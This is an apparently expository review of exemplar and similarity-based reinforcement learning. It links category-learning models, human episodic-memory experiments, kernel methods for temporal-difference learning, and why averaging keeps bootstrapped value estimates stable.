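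Human data also support other parts of ALCOVE. People learn categories faster when fewer dimensions are relevant, and ALCOVE reproduces the order of difficulty. It can't stretch space diagonally, which makes categories with a diagonal boundary harder for it to learn, and people also tend to take longer to learn them. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, compared ALCOVE with exemplar models that lacked error-driven learning and with networks that lacked exemplars, and found that only the combination of exemplars and error-driven learning accounted for all the main qualitative results. *The Effect of Feedback on Attention Allocation in Category Learning* describes eye-movement experiments that also fit the model, in which people looked more at relevant features and less at irrelevant ones as they learned.

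### From labels to values

Most of ALCOVE carries over directly to reinforcement learning.

| Category learning | Value learning |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | State, or state and action |
| Correct category label | Observed return or TD target |
| Association weight | Exemplar value |
| Label minus output | TD error |
| Attention weight on a dimension | Attention weight on a state variable |
| Choice of a category | Choice of an action |

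Jones and Cañas argue that reinforcement learning and category learning complement each other. Reinforcement learning has a sophisticated error signal but in its simplest form uses it only to adjust a number in a table, while category learning models use a trivial error signal to reshape a whole representation. Their Q-ALCOVE model puts the temporal-difference error into the learning rules of Kruschke's ALCOVE model, and they report that it fits data from a human experiment.

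The correspondence is weakest at the error signal. In a category experiment, the label arrives at once and is correct, or at least comes from outside the learner. In reinforcement learning, much of the reward may come later, and the TD target depends on the learner's own estimates. If these estimates all start at zero, then on an agent's first direct run to the goal in cliffworld, the last state before the goal gets a target of 50 and the state before that gets −1. Their true values are 50 and 44. Learning attention weights from the resulting errors would push the agent to separate two neighbouring states that it should treat as nearly alike. Later visits will correct the targets, but by then the similarity function may have changed.

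The learner's choices also decide which exemplars it collects. In a category experiment, the researcher picks the items and gives the right answer even after a mistake, whereas an agent that learns only from its own choices learns nothing about an action it passes up. Suppose a new option pays 0 or 10 with equal chance, and an agent that always picks the option with the higher estimate knows that another option is worth 4. If the first try pays 10, the agent comes back, and later results pull its estimate towards the true average of 5. If the first try pays 0, the agent never returns. The underestimate stays in memory, and an exemplar learner extends it to similar options.

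### Case-based decisions

Economists arrived at a close relative of these models by another route. In 1995 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed case-based decision theory, an alternative to the standard account in which people assign probabilities to every possible state of the world. A decision-maker remembers cases, each consisting of a problem $q$, the act chosen, and the result $r$. Faced with a new problem $p$, the decision-maker scores each act $a$ by the cases in which it was chosen:

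$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)} \text{sim}(p,q)\,u(r)$$

Here $u(r)$ is the utility of the result. The score is a sum, so it depends on how many times someone has tried an option. If someone has eaten five times at one restaurant, with a utility of 1 each time, and once at another, with a utility of 4, and all the cases are fully similar to tonight's problem, the first restaurant wins by 5 to 4. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider a version that divides by the total similarity, in which the second restaurant wins by 4 to 1.

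An act with no relevant cases scores zero, so zero separates results that are good enough from those that aren't. Someone who faces the same problem repeatedly will stay with the first act that gives positive results and never find out whether an untried one is better. In the basic theory each act leads to its own result, so there is no need to divide credit for a later reward among several earlier decisions.

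### Do people consult single episodes?

Category experiments show that people generalise from examples, but not how they choose for reward. Someone could keep a running average for each option and forget the separate occasions. Gershman and Daw propose that people look up individual episodes, which leads to different predictions.

Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017), in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*, first reanalysed the choices of 20 people among four slot machines whose payoffs drifted over time. They compared a standard running average with a model that recalls a single past trial for each machine, with recent trials more likely to be recalled. If the recall probabilities equal the average's weights, the two estimates are the same in expectation, but the recalled one varies from choice to choice, so an old reward can occasionally have a large effect.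 The recall model fitted all 20 people's choices better.

Their second experiment tested the idea directly. People made 130 choices between two machines, each winning or losing $5, and every choice produced a ticket with a unique picture. At 32 points the researchers showed a picture and asked whether the person recognised it. On average the ticket came from 39 trials earlier. In a running average with a learning rate of 0.1, that trial's influence would by then have fallen to under 2% of its original size. Yet the reminder made people more likely to choose the machine on the ticket next if it had won, and less likely if it had lost. The effect was about as strong as that of a reward received two or three trials ago. The recall model fitted 19 of the 21 participants better. The pictures gave people a strong reason to remember individual trials, but the first experiment had no such incentive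 and its results supported the same idea.

Forming these memories may interfere with learning from reward. Wimmer, Braun and colleagues (2014), in *Episodic Memory Encoding Interferes with Reward Learning and Decreases Striatal Prediction Errors*, asked people to choose between two coloured squares with drifting chances of reward, and laid an irrelevant object picture over each square. Better memory for the pictures went with poorer reward learning and weaker prediction-error signals in the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in such learning. At the moment of choice, activity in the striatum was also more closely coupled with activity in the hippocampus, which supports memory for events.

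People who can draw on both running averages and memories of single episodes should rely more on the episodes when their averages are out of date. *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory* (Nicholas, Daw and colleagues, 2022) tested this online with 254 people and a replication sample of 223. On each trial, people chose between cards from two decks. The "lucky" deck paid 63 cents on average and the other paid 37. The decks swapped every 10 trials on average in one condition and every 20 in the other. Each card also showed an object. A chosen object could reappear once, 9 to 30 trials later, and paid the same amount as before.

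Trials on which the two sources disagreed showed which one people relied on, for example when the lucky deck showed an object that had paid only 20 cents. On these trials, people chose according to the object's past payoff more often when the decks swapped frequently. Within each condition, they also did so more often when a model of their learning estimated that they were more uncertain about the decks, as it did just after a swap. This is sensible because averaging over many trials reduces variance but introduces bias after a swap, when most of those trials reflect which deck used to be lucky.

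Iyer, Gerraty and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot reinforcement learning decisions engage the hippocampus*, ran a similar task with 31 people in a brain scanner. Both the deck's estimated value and the old card's value affected choices, and the old card's effect was again strongest soon after a swap. Activity in the hippocampus was higher when a choice fitted the remembered value of a card. But it also rose with the learned value of the chosen deck, so the scans don't show that episodes and averages are handled by cleanly separate brain regions.

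These experiments are good evidence that one remembered event can change a choice, but weaker evidence for similarity-weighted averaging, because a returning object is identical to the one in memory and participants choose among the same slot machines throughout. The best-fitting model in Bornstein and colleagues' study uses just one past trial, selected by how recent it is. But Bornstein and colleagues cite research by Plonsky and colleagues in which a model did better by using occasions that followed a similar run of outcomes.

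Model fits alone can't show which mechanism underlies human choice. *An Episodic Memory Model Can Account for Reinforcement Learning in Humans* describes a single memory-based model that can imitate people and several standard reinforcement learning models on two tasks, using different parameter settings. *Why might animals remember?* notes that evidence about the use of episodic memory in particular learning algorithms is harder to get than evidence about visible behaviour such as food caching.

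Human memory is also a biased record of returns. Qasim, Panov and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal-cingulate dynamics in the human brain link reinforcement-learning and memory*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of neurosurgical patients during a gambling task, and found that better-than-expected rewards predicted which images the patients later remembered. If an option pays 0 or 10 equally often, and someone remembers 80% of the tens and 50% of the zeros, the average of the remembered payments is about 6.2 instead of 5. Choosing can also change memory. Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, had people choose repeatedly, without seeing any outcomes, between items they had learned to associate with rewards. Afterwards people preferred the items they had already chosen to others of equal value.

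### Similarity or rules

Other psychologists hold that people learn explicit rules, such as "a sandwich is food between two pieces of bread". Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024) review this long dispute in *Unifying principles of generalization*. A rule applies immediately to cases unlike any seen before, and people can combine it with other rules. But rules fit exceptions such as open sandwiches poorly, and there are unlimited possible rules to search through. Similarity is flexible and easy to compute, but critics say it is too flexible, because any two things are alike in countless ways.

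Category experiments have not consistently favoured one kind of model. In Choi's *Evaluating categorization and connectionistic models of conceptual rule learning*, the exemplar model ALCOVE fitted people's learning of logical rules better than the rule model RULEX, even though the task should favour a rule-based model. *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli* describes an experiment by Yang and Lewandowsky in which people could perform perfectly with or without attending to a context dimension. Some used the dimension and some didn't. ATRIUM, which combines rules and exemplars, accounted for both groups, while ALCOVE had difficulty doing so.

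Experiments on learning a numerical relationship are harder to explain by exemplar averaging. As Wu and colleagues recount, J. Douglas Carroll showed in 1963 that people who learn how an output depends on an input will predict outputs beyond any they have seen. In 1997 DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel trained people on the middle of a scale and tested them on both ends. People continued the trend, and when the relationship was a straight line, their predictions stayed fairly close to it.

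No average of the observed outputs can fall outside their range. In the earlier example with exemplars at 0, 1 and 3, the estimate stays at 8.98 beyond state 3, whereas extending the line through the last two exemplars gives 16 at state 5. DeLosh and colleagues proposed a hybrid model that retrieves exemplars by similarity and then extends a straight line from them. It matched people's extrapolations better than exemplar associations alone did. Extending the line could also help a value learner in a corridor where value rises steadily towards an unvisited goal, but if the corridor ends in a cliff, 16 is a much worse estimate than 8.98.

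Wu and colleagues conclude that hybrid theories, many of them Bayesian, have largely replaced the old opposition between rules and similarity. Shepard's argument already contains the main idea, because each possible consequential region is a rule with sharp edges, and averaging over many regions produces a smooth similarity gradient. Bayesian concept learning adds a preference for narrow rules. If a teacher picks examples from inside the category, a region of size $|h|$ has a likelihood of $1/|h|^n$ after $n$ examples that fall within it. After three examples, a region twice as wide as another has an eighth of its likelihood, so generalisation narrows around the examples as their number grows.

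For numerical predictions, the corresponding hybrid is Gaussian process regression, which uses a similarity function to define a probability distribution over functions and gives both an estimate and its uncertainty. If the similarity function depends only on closeness, the estimate still returns to a default value far from the data. The learner can continue a trend only if its similarity function allows for trends.

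## Two meanings of "kernel" and how exemplar averaging relates to each

Gaussian process regression belongs to a large family of statistical techniques called kernel methods. Foster and Jones place their similarity-weighted average in this family too, with psychological similarity as the kernel. If they are right, much existing theory applies to exemplar learners. But the word "kernel" has two meanings, and a result about one kind of kernel may not hold for the other.

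In *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, Long, Li and Wu (2026) use similarity weighting to estimate where actions lead, and note that their kernel is not the one in the "kernel trick". Carden (2014) draws the same distinction in *Convergence of a Q-learning Variant for Continuous States and Actions*. Similarity weighting and kernel-trick methods both produce weighted sums of kernel values, but they compute the weights differently.

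### Smoothing kernels

A smoothing kernel is a similarity function that serves only to weight a local average. It is usually largest at distance zero and falls off from there. Given points $x_i$ with observed values $y_i$, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which dates from 1964, is

$$\hat m(x) = \frac{\sum_i K\big((x-x_i)/h\big)\,y_i}{\sum_i K\big((x-x_i)/h\big)}$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the points are states and the observed values are returns or TD targets, the kernel-weighted average is exactly the exemplar average. With $K(u) = e^{-|u|}$ and $h = 1$, the exemplars at states 0, 1 and 3, which store the values 2, 4 and 10, again give 4.85 at state 1.5.

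Carden builds a version of Q-learning on this estimator. At each step the agent stores the state, the action and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Its action values are Nadaraya-Watson averages of these targets. The same averages can be computed with a Q-learning update, which moves the old estimate towards each new target by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, where $\alpha$ is the new exemplar's share of the total similarity so far. For state 1.5, the first exemplar sets the estimate to 2. The second, with a share of 0.73, moves it to 3.46, and the third, with a share of 0.21, moves it to 4.85.

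Foster and Jones's model uses the same formula, but its exemplar values are coefficients that the agent learns from errors, so it isn't a Nadaraya-Watson estimate of anything the agent observed.

Statisticians usually narrow the bandwidth as data accumulate. Carden quotes a rule of thumb, $h = n^{-1/(4+d)}$ for $n$ observations in $d$ dimensions, which assumes data with unit variance. In one dimension, the bandwidth shrinks from 0.40 with 100 observations to 0.16 with 10,000. In eight dimensions, it shrinks only from 0.68 to 0.46. The rule gives the same bandwidth whether values change gently or abruptly between states, and Carden treats it only as a starting point.

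### Positive-definite kernels

In machine learning, a kernel is usually a function $k(x,y)$ that equals the inner product of feature vectors for $x$ and $y$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, $(1+xy)^2$ is the inner product of $(1, \sqrt2\,x, x^2)$ and $(1, \sqrt2\,y, y^2)$. For $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, both calculations give 49. Using $(1+xy)^2$ to get the inner product without listing the features is called the kernel trick.

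There is a test for such functions that does not require finding the features. For any states $x_i$ and any numbers $c_i$, positive or negative, the kernel must satisfy

$$\sum_i \sum_j c_i\,c_j\,k(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$$

The double sum is the squared length of the vector $\sum_i c_i\,\phi(x_i)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of $x$, so it can't be negative. A symmetric function is a positive-definite kernel if its double sum is non-negative for every choice of states $x_i$ and numbers $c_i$.

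The similarity function $e^{-|x-y|}$ is an inner product of features. Each input $x$ has one feature for every point $t$ on the real line, with value $\sqrt2\,e^{-(t-x)}$ if $t \ge x$ and zero otherwise. Multiplying the features of $x$ and $y$ and integrating over $t$ gives $e^{-|x-y|}$. No agent could store infinitely many features, but a method that needs only their inner products can use the similarities instead.

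Some functions are kernels in only one sense. The function $(1+xy)^2$ is positive definite but would make a poor smoothing kernel, because state 1 has similarity 4 with itself and 121 with state 10. Conversely, a function that gives two states similarity 1 if they are at most one unit apart and 0 otherwise produces a good local average but is not positive definite. If it were, each similarity would be the inner product of two feature vectors. States 0 and 1 would then need identical vectors, because their similarity to each other equals the similarity of each to itself. The same applies to states 1 and 2, so states 0 and 2 would also have identical vectors and therefore similarity 1, but their similarity is 0.

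Fitting a linear function to infinitely many features might seem to require infinitely many weights. The representer theorem shows that, for a broad class of fitting problems, the best function is a weighted sum of similarities to the data points:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

Jones and Cañas's unnormalised exemplar sum has this form. The usual way to choose the coefficients is to minimise the squared errors plus a regularisation penalty, which is a number $\lambda$ times the double sum above. The solution is $c = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$, where $K$ is now the matrix of similarities between exemplars, $I$ is the identity matrix and $y$ is the list of observed values.

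The penalty is high for functions that give similar states very different values. Take two states 0.1 apart, with similarity 0.905. A function that gives both states a value of 1 has coefficients of 0.52 each, and the double sum is 1.05. A function that gives them values of 1 and −1 has coefficients of 10.5 and −10.5, and the double sum is 21. The method will fit such a contrast only if the data outweigh the penalty. The penalty helps if similar states usually have similar values, but it slows learning at a cliff edge, where neighbouring states have very different values.

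### The same exemplars, two estimates

With $\lambda = 0$, the representer form passes exactly through the data. For the exemplars at 0, 1 and 3, the coefficients are then 0.61, 2.47 and 9.64. The fitted function equals the posterior mean of a noise-free Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero.

| State | Similarity-weighted average | Zero-mean kernel interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.85 | 3.79 |
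| 3 | 8.98 | 10 |
| 5 | 8.98 | 1.35 |

At state 5, two units from the nearest exemplar, the interpolator's estimate is $10e^{-2} = 1.35$. Any unnormalised sum with this kernel falls towards zero away from the data. The exemplar average is still 8.98 there because it divides the weighted sum by the total similarity.

Both estimates at state 1.5 can be written as weighted sums of the stored values 2, 4 and 10. The average uses weights of 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The interpolator uses 0, 0.587 and 0.144, which add up to only 0.731, and the remaining 0.269 goes to the default value of zero. This pulls the estimate down to 3.79, below the values at both neighbouring exemplars. The exemplar at 0 gets no weight because, with this kernel on a line, the exemplar at 1 already provides any information it could add about the value at state 1.5. The average does not correct for this overlap, so it gives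 weight to both exemplars.

A designer can also choose a default other than zero. If the default is 5.33, the plain average of the stored values, the interpolator gives 5.22 at state 1.5 and 5.96 at state 5.

If the 10 at state 3 is noise from one lucky episode, the interpolator still returns 10, while the average returns 8.98. Adding a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ lowers the kernel estimate there to 5.12. Both the average and the penalty smooth the data by pulling an unusual value towards its neighbours, but the penalty also pulls it towards the default.

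The Gaussian process's uncertainty also varies between states. In this example, the variance is 1 everywhere before any data, and afterwards it is 0 at state 3, 0.61 at state 1.5 and 0.98 at state 5. The high variance at state 5 shows that the agent's estimate of 1.35 there is little more than the default.

### Exemplars as features

An exemplar's activation depends on the current state, so it is also a feature of that state. Foster and Jones compare it to a "receptive field", the region of states to which the exemplar responds. The estimate $\tilde V(S) = \sum_E v(E)\,a(E)$ is linear in these features, with the exemplar values as weights. It can still vary with the state in complicated, nonlinear ways, because the activations do.

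This duality helps explain the role of schemas in their model. One tic-tac-toe schema contains three X's in a row along an edge of the board. It matches every board with that pattern perfectly, whatever is in the other squares, so its activation works much like a feature that detects a win. As a learner adds schemas, it can move gradually from comparing whole remembered boards to using general features.

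The model is linear only while the pool of exemplars, their attention weights and the similarity function stay fixed. A new exemplar adds a feature. In an average, it also changes all the old features, because it increases the total by which the agent divides. In an unnormalised sum, the old features stay the same.

The duality also settles whether learning by averages is a kernel method in the second sense. After an error $\delta$ at state $S$, the update rule changes the estimate at another state $S'$ by $\alpha\,\delta\,\kappa(S,S')$, where

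$$\kappa(S,S') = \sum_E a_S(E)\,a_{S'}(E)$$

and $a_S(E)$ is the activation of exemplar $E$ in state $S$. This is an inner product of two lists of activations, so $\kappa$ is positive definite whatever similarity function the agent uses. Foster and Jones's claim is therefore correct for a fixed pool, but the positive-definite kernel is $\kappa$, not psychological similarity itself.

The similarity function and $\kappa$ can differ a lot. In the example, state 1.5 has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.61 to state 1 and 0.22 to state 3. The corresponding values of $\kappa$ are 0.42, 0.45 and 0.25, so an error at 1.5 changed the estimate at state 1 more than the estimate at 1.5 itself. To find out which states' estimates an error at one state will change, a designer has to look at $\kappa$, which depends on the stored exemplars as well as on the similarity function.

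### Does similarity have to be positive definite?

A similarity-weighted average needs only non-negative similarities that don't all equal zero. Kernel ridge regression and Gaussian processes need a positive-definite similarity function, and many similarity functions from psychology are positive definite. If distance is the sum of the differences along each dimension, then $e^{-d}$ is a product of one-dimensional exponentials, and a product of positive-definite kernels is also positive definite. The same argument applies to Medin and Schaffer's context model, which multiplies similarities across dimensions.

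These feature vectors give a second measure of distance between states. If every state has similarity 1 to itself, the squared distance between two feature vectors is $2 - 2k(x,y)$. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008), in *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality*, point out two properties of the representation that follows from Shepard's exponential law. First, distances have an upper limit. With the kernel $e^{-|x-y|}$ they stay below $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so once two states are very different, moving them further apart hardly changes the distance between their feature vectors. Second, distances along a line don't add up. States 0 and 1 are 1.12 apart, as are states 1 and 2, but states 0 and 2 are only 1.32 apart. Similarity still decreases with distance, so psychologists can use a feature space without committing to ordinary straight-line geometry.

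Similarity based on analogy is harder to fit into this framework. Foster and Jones match the objects and relations of one situation to those of another, score every possible mapping $M$ with a function $\Phi(M)$, and keep the best:

$$\text{sim}(S,E) = \exp\big(\theta \max_M \Phi(M)\big)$$

Taking a maximum can destroy positive-definiteness. A simplified version, which scores a mapping only by the number of links that coincide, is enough to show this. Suppose that each situation has six objects, some of them joined by links, and each shared link multiplies similarity by 1.5. Consider five patterns:

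- A: a chain of three links
- B: a chain of two links and a separate link
- C: a chain of four links
- D: a chain of three links, with a fourth branching off an inner object
- E: a chain of three links and a separate link

A and B share two links, and each fits inside C, D and E. Any two of C, D and E share three links. The similarities are therefore 1.5² = 2.25 between A and B, 1.5³ = 3.375 for every other pair, 3.375 for A or B with itself, and 1.5⁴ = 5.06 for C, D or E with itself. With weights of 2, 2, −1, −1 and −1 for A to E, the double sum is −0.56.

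No feature vectors can produce these similarities. In a Gaussian process, where the kernel gives the covariance between values, $2V(A) + 2V(B) - V(C) - V(D) - V(E)$ would have a variance of −0.56, which is impossible. A similarity-weighted average over the same five patterns is still well defined.

The failure depends on how steeply similarity falls off. If each shared link at least doubles similarity, these five patterns pass the test, though a larger set might still fail. In Foster and Jones's tic-tac-toe model, the possible mappings are the eight rotations and reflections of the board. Adding up $e^{\theta\Phi(M)}$ over all eight, instead of keeping only the best, would guarantee a positive-definite kernel. But the sum would also include poor matches, which taking the maximum excludes.

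### Kernels and temporal-difference learning

Ordinary kernel regression needs a target value for each state, but an agent observes rewards and transitions. In *Kernelized Value Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor and Parr (2009) compare several kernel methods for estimating values from these observations when the policy is fixed.

One is kernelised least-squares TD, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2005. Least-squares TD solves directly for the weights at which TD updates would balance out over the data, instead of approaching them in small steps. The kernelised version expresses the value function as a weighted sum of similarities. For one trajectory that ends after its last reward, the estimate is

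$$\hat V(s) = \mathbf{k}(s)^\top (KHK)^{-1} K\,\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(s)$ lists the similarities of $s$ to the visited states, $K$ holds the similarities among those states, and $\mathbf{r}$ lists the rewards. The matrix $H$ has ones on its diagonal and $-\gamma$ just to the right of them, so multiplying the vector of state values by $H$ gives each state's value minus the discounted value of the next state.

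If no state repeats and $K$ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to $\mathbf{k}(s)^\top K^{-1}(H^{-1}\mathbf{r})$, where $H^{-1}\mathbf{r}$ is the list of observed returns. In the three-step run to the goal in cliffworld, with rewards of −1, −1 and 50, the returns are 38.6, 44 and 50. Without regularisation, the method therefore interpolates the observed returns, including their noise. Xu and colleagues used no explicit regularisation, but they reduced the number of exemplars, which Taylor and Parr suggest may have had a similar effect.

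Gaussian-process TD, from Engel and colleagues in the same year, starts with a probability distribution over value functions. It treats each reward as a noisy observation of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$. The mean estimate is

$$\hat V(s) = \mathbf{k}(s)^\top H^\top (HKH^\top + \Sigma)^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. Suppose an agent moves from state 0 to state 1 and receives a reward of 10, with no noise, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the exponential kernel. If it knows nothing else, its estimates become 5.83 for state 0 and −4.64 for state 1. The reward shows only that $V(0) - 0.9\,V(1) = 10$, and the zero-mean prior favours splitting the difference. If the agent then learns that the episode ends after state 1 with no further reward, the estimates become 10 and 0. A similarity-weighted average with the usual update would instead have raised both estimates after the first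 step.

Taylor and Parr show that both methods amount to learning a model of the environment. Their own method uses kernel regression to make two predictions from a state: its reward, and how similar the next state will be to each exemplar. Applying the second prediction repeatedly gives the expected reward one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. Adding up these rewards with discounting gives

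$$\hat V(s) = \mathbf{k}(s)^\top (K - \gamma K')^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $K'$ holds the similarities of the observed next states to the exemplars. Along a trajectory, $K - \gamma K'$ equals $HK$, so without regularisation this gives the same values as kernelised least-squares TD. With suitable regularisation, it also matches the mean of Gaussian-process TD and that of an earlier Gaussian-process method by Rasmussen and Kuss, which learns a transition model explicitly. The methods can still give different estimates in practice, because they regularise differently.

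Taylor and Parr also use the equivalence to split the Bellman error, the amount by which a set of estimates fails to satisfy the Bellman equation, into an error in predicting rewards and an error in predicting the next state's similarities. The largest error in the values is at most the largest Bellman error divided by $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a Bellman error of 1 allows a value error of up to 10. A designer can estimate the two parts separately on held-out data and regularise each accordingly. For example, two corridors may look alike and give the same immediate reward, but one leads to a goal and the other to a cliff. Generalising between them will then give accurate reward predictions but inaccurate transition predictions.

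### How much data the estimates need

Duan, Wang and Wainwright (2021), in *Optimal policy evaluation using kernel-based temporal difference methods*, analyse a regularised form of kernelised least-squares TD. They assume a fixed policy, a known reward function, and $n$ independent transitions from the long-run distribution of states. Their bound depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues shrink, which measures how many independent patterns it can fit. For the exponential kernel on a bounded stretch of line, with enough data and leaving out constants, it has the form

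$$\text{squared error} \lesssim R^{2/3}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,n}\right)^{2/3}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the TD errors at the solution. $R$ limits the size of the value function and how sharply the difference between it and the reward function can change between similar states. Eight times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter, and the bound is larger when the value function changes abruptly between similar states. Duan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds for two classes of problems, so no method can achieve a better rate across those classes.

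Looking further ahead makes learning harder, to a degree that depends on the problem. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 10 to 100 steps. For this kernel, the bound on the squared error then grows about 460-fold in the hard problems that Duan and colleagues constructed, where $R$ and $\sigma^2$ grow with the horizon, and about 22-fold in their easy problems, where both stay constant.

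These bounds cover only estimation error, which is the distance from the solution the method would reach with unlimited data. If the kernel's function space can't represent the true values, that solution may be wrong, and more data will not correct it.

Guarantees for agents that choose their own actions also depend on the assumptions made about similarity. Long and colleagues assume only that nearby states and actions have similar rewards and lead to similar distributions of next states. They bound the regret, which is the total reward an agent loses over $K$ episodes by not following the best policy from the start. With two state dimensions and one action dimension, their bound grows as $K^{5/6}$. They compare this line of work with research on positive-definite kernels, including a 2020 result by Yang and colleagues in which regret grows only as $\sqrt{K}$ for a Gaussian-shaped kernel.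 Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, $K^{5/6}$ is 100,000 and $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000. Research on positive-definite kernels has since turned to agents that explore before they know the rewards, as in a 2025 paper by Kayal and colleagues.

The slower growth in Yang and colleagues' result depends on the much stronger assumption that applying the Bellman equation once to any bounded estimates produces a function of limited size in the kernel's feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, this rules out sudden jumps in value, such as at the edge of a cliff.

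## Why averaging keeps bootstrapped learning stable

When a learner stores a separate value for each state, repeated passes through the Bellman equation bring any starting guess closer to the true values. Generalising between passes can prevent this, because the learner computes each new set of targets from its own estimates. If generalising enlarges an error, the next pass starts from the larger error and may enlarge it again.

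### Divergence on simple tasks

Boyan and Moore (1994) found in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this happens even on easy tasks. They took a sample of states, used the known rules of the task to compute a one-step target for each, fitted a function to the targets, and used that function to compute the next targets. Their values are costs, so lower is better.

In the simplest task, the agent moves around a square in steps of length 0.05, each costing 0.5, towards a goal in the upper right corner. The true cost is linear, $20 - 10x - 10y$. Linear regression on 256 random states found the optimal policy, but only after more than 500 passes. Boyan and Moore call this "lucky" convergence, because the linear model fitted the intermediate values badly. Quadratic regression diverged, even though it fitted the targets more closely at every pass.

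The intermediate values caused the trouble. After ten passes, the estimates cover only the next ten steps, so the correct intermediate cost is 5 for every state more than ten steps from the goal, and it slopes down to 0 near the goal. A quadratic fitted to both the plateau and the slope is too low in the opposite corner. On the next pass, states near that corner have a neighbour further from the goal whose estimated cost is too low, so their targets fall too. The error grows with each pass, and the resulting policy sends the agent away from the goal.

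Boyan and Moore also tried a square with puddles that the agent is penalised for crossing, and a car that must first reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Besides polynomials, they used a neural network and locally weighted regression, which fits a separate regression for each query, giving nearby points more weight.

| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Locally weighted regression | Neural network |
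|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square | Lucky | Diverged | Good | Lucky |
| Square with puddles | – | – | Diverged | Diverged |
| Car on the hill | – | – | Good | Diverged |

Locally weighted regression reliably diverged on the puddle task, even though it could fit the true costs almost perfectly. A method that can represent the correct values may therefore still fail to learn them.

Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, avoids bootstrapping. It starts by fitting a function to the goal states, whose cost is zero. For every other sampled state, it tries each action and simulates the current policy from the resulting state. If the simulation reaches the goal at about the predicted cost or less, the state joins the training set with the cost of that actual path. The method found near-optimal policies for every combination of task and fitter in the table. With the neural network on the hill,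 it stopped after 14 passes and left out 50 states near a jump in the true costs, which at least showed where the fit was failing. But Grow-Support needs a simulator, and in a random environment it would need several simulations per state.

### The contraction argument

In *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, Gordon (1995) kept bootstrapping and restricted the function approximator instead. His stability proof covers averagers, which are methods that compute each estimate as a fixed weighted average of the target values, with non-negative weights that sum to at most one. Both k-nearest-neighbour averaging and similarity-weighted averages qualify.

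Stachurski (2006), in *Continuous State Dynamic Programming via Nonexpansive Approximation*, writes out the argument for kernel averages. Suppose two learners have the same exemplars and similarity function but different exemplar values, $v_i$ and $w_i$. At state $x$, both give exemplar $i$ the weight $\lambda_i(x)$. Their estimates $\hat v(x)$ and $\hat w(x)$ then differ by

$$|\hat w(x) - \hat v(x)| = \Big|\sum_i \lambda_i(x)\,(w_i - v_i)\Big| \le \sum_i \lambda_i(x)\,|w_i - v_i| \le \max_i |w_i - v_i|$$

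If two learners average over the same exemplars with the same weights, their estimates never differ by more than the largest gap between their stored values. Suppose the exemplars are at states 0, 1 and 3, and one learner stores the values 2, 4 and 10 while the other stores 5, 3 and 10. The largest gap is 3, but at state 1.5 the estimates differ by only 0.06, because the differences at 0 and 1 have opposite signs and nearly cancel once weighted by similarity.

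Next, each learner computes new targets from the Bellman equation. As with a table, the two learners' targets for any one action differ by at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between their estimates. Using the best action's value doesn't widen this gap. If no action's value differs by more than 2.7 between the learners, the values of their best actions can't differ by more than 2.7 either, even if those actions are different.

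A full round of averaging and computing targets therefore shrinks the largest gap between two sets of values to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Only one set of values can remain unchanged after a round, since a gap between two such sets would have to both shrink and stay the same. Repeated rounds converge to this set from any starting guess, at the same minimum rate as with a table.

### How extrapolation breaks it

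A straight line fitted through two exemplars can magnify differences in their values, which an average cannot do. If the exemplars are states 0 and 1, with values $v_0$ and $v_1$, the line's estimate at state 3 is $3v_1 - 2v_0$. The weights sum to one, but one of them is negative. If two learners have the same value for state 0 and their values for state 1 differ by 1, their estimates for state 3 differ by 3.

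Suppose state 0 ends the episode, state 1 leads to state 3, and every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. The learner starts with the correct value of 0 for state 0 and an estimate of 1 for state 1. A straight line through these two values gives 3 at state 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next target for state 1 is therefore 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, then 7.29, and after ten passes it is over 20,000. A similarity-weighted average with similarity $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between states, gives the exemplar at state 1 a weight of 0.73 at state 3. The error at state 1 is then multiplied by 0.9 × 0.73 ≈ 0.66 on each pass and falls to about 0.015 after ten.

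Between 0 and 1, both of the line's weights are non-negative, so linear interpolation is safe. But a regression line fitted to more than two points can have negative weights even within the range of the data. For exemplars at 0, 1 and 2, the least-squares line at state 0 has weights of 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6, and can turn a largest gap of 1 into a gap of 1.33. Locally weighted regression can do the same, because it also fits lines. Convergence is then no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible. Boyan and Moore's locally weighted regression converged on two of their three tasks.

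Stachurski notes that least-squares fits often don't increase the average squared difference between two functions, whereas the Bellman update shrinks the largest difference. A step that doesn't increase one of these differences can still increase the other, so the two properties together don't prove that learning is stable.

Unnormalised sums aren't averagers either. With an exemplar at every whole number and similarity $e^{-d}$, the similarities at any exemplar sum to 2.16. If a learner stores its targets as exemplar values and adds up the weighted values without dividing by this sum, a gap of 1 everywhere can grow to 0.9 × 2.16 = 1.95 after one round with a discount factor of 0.9.

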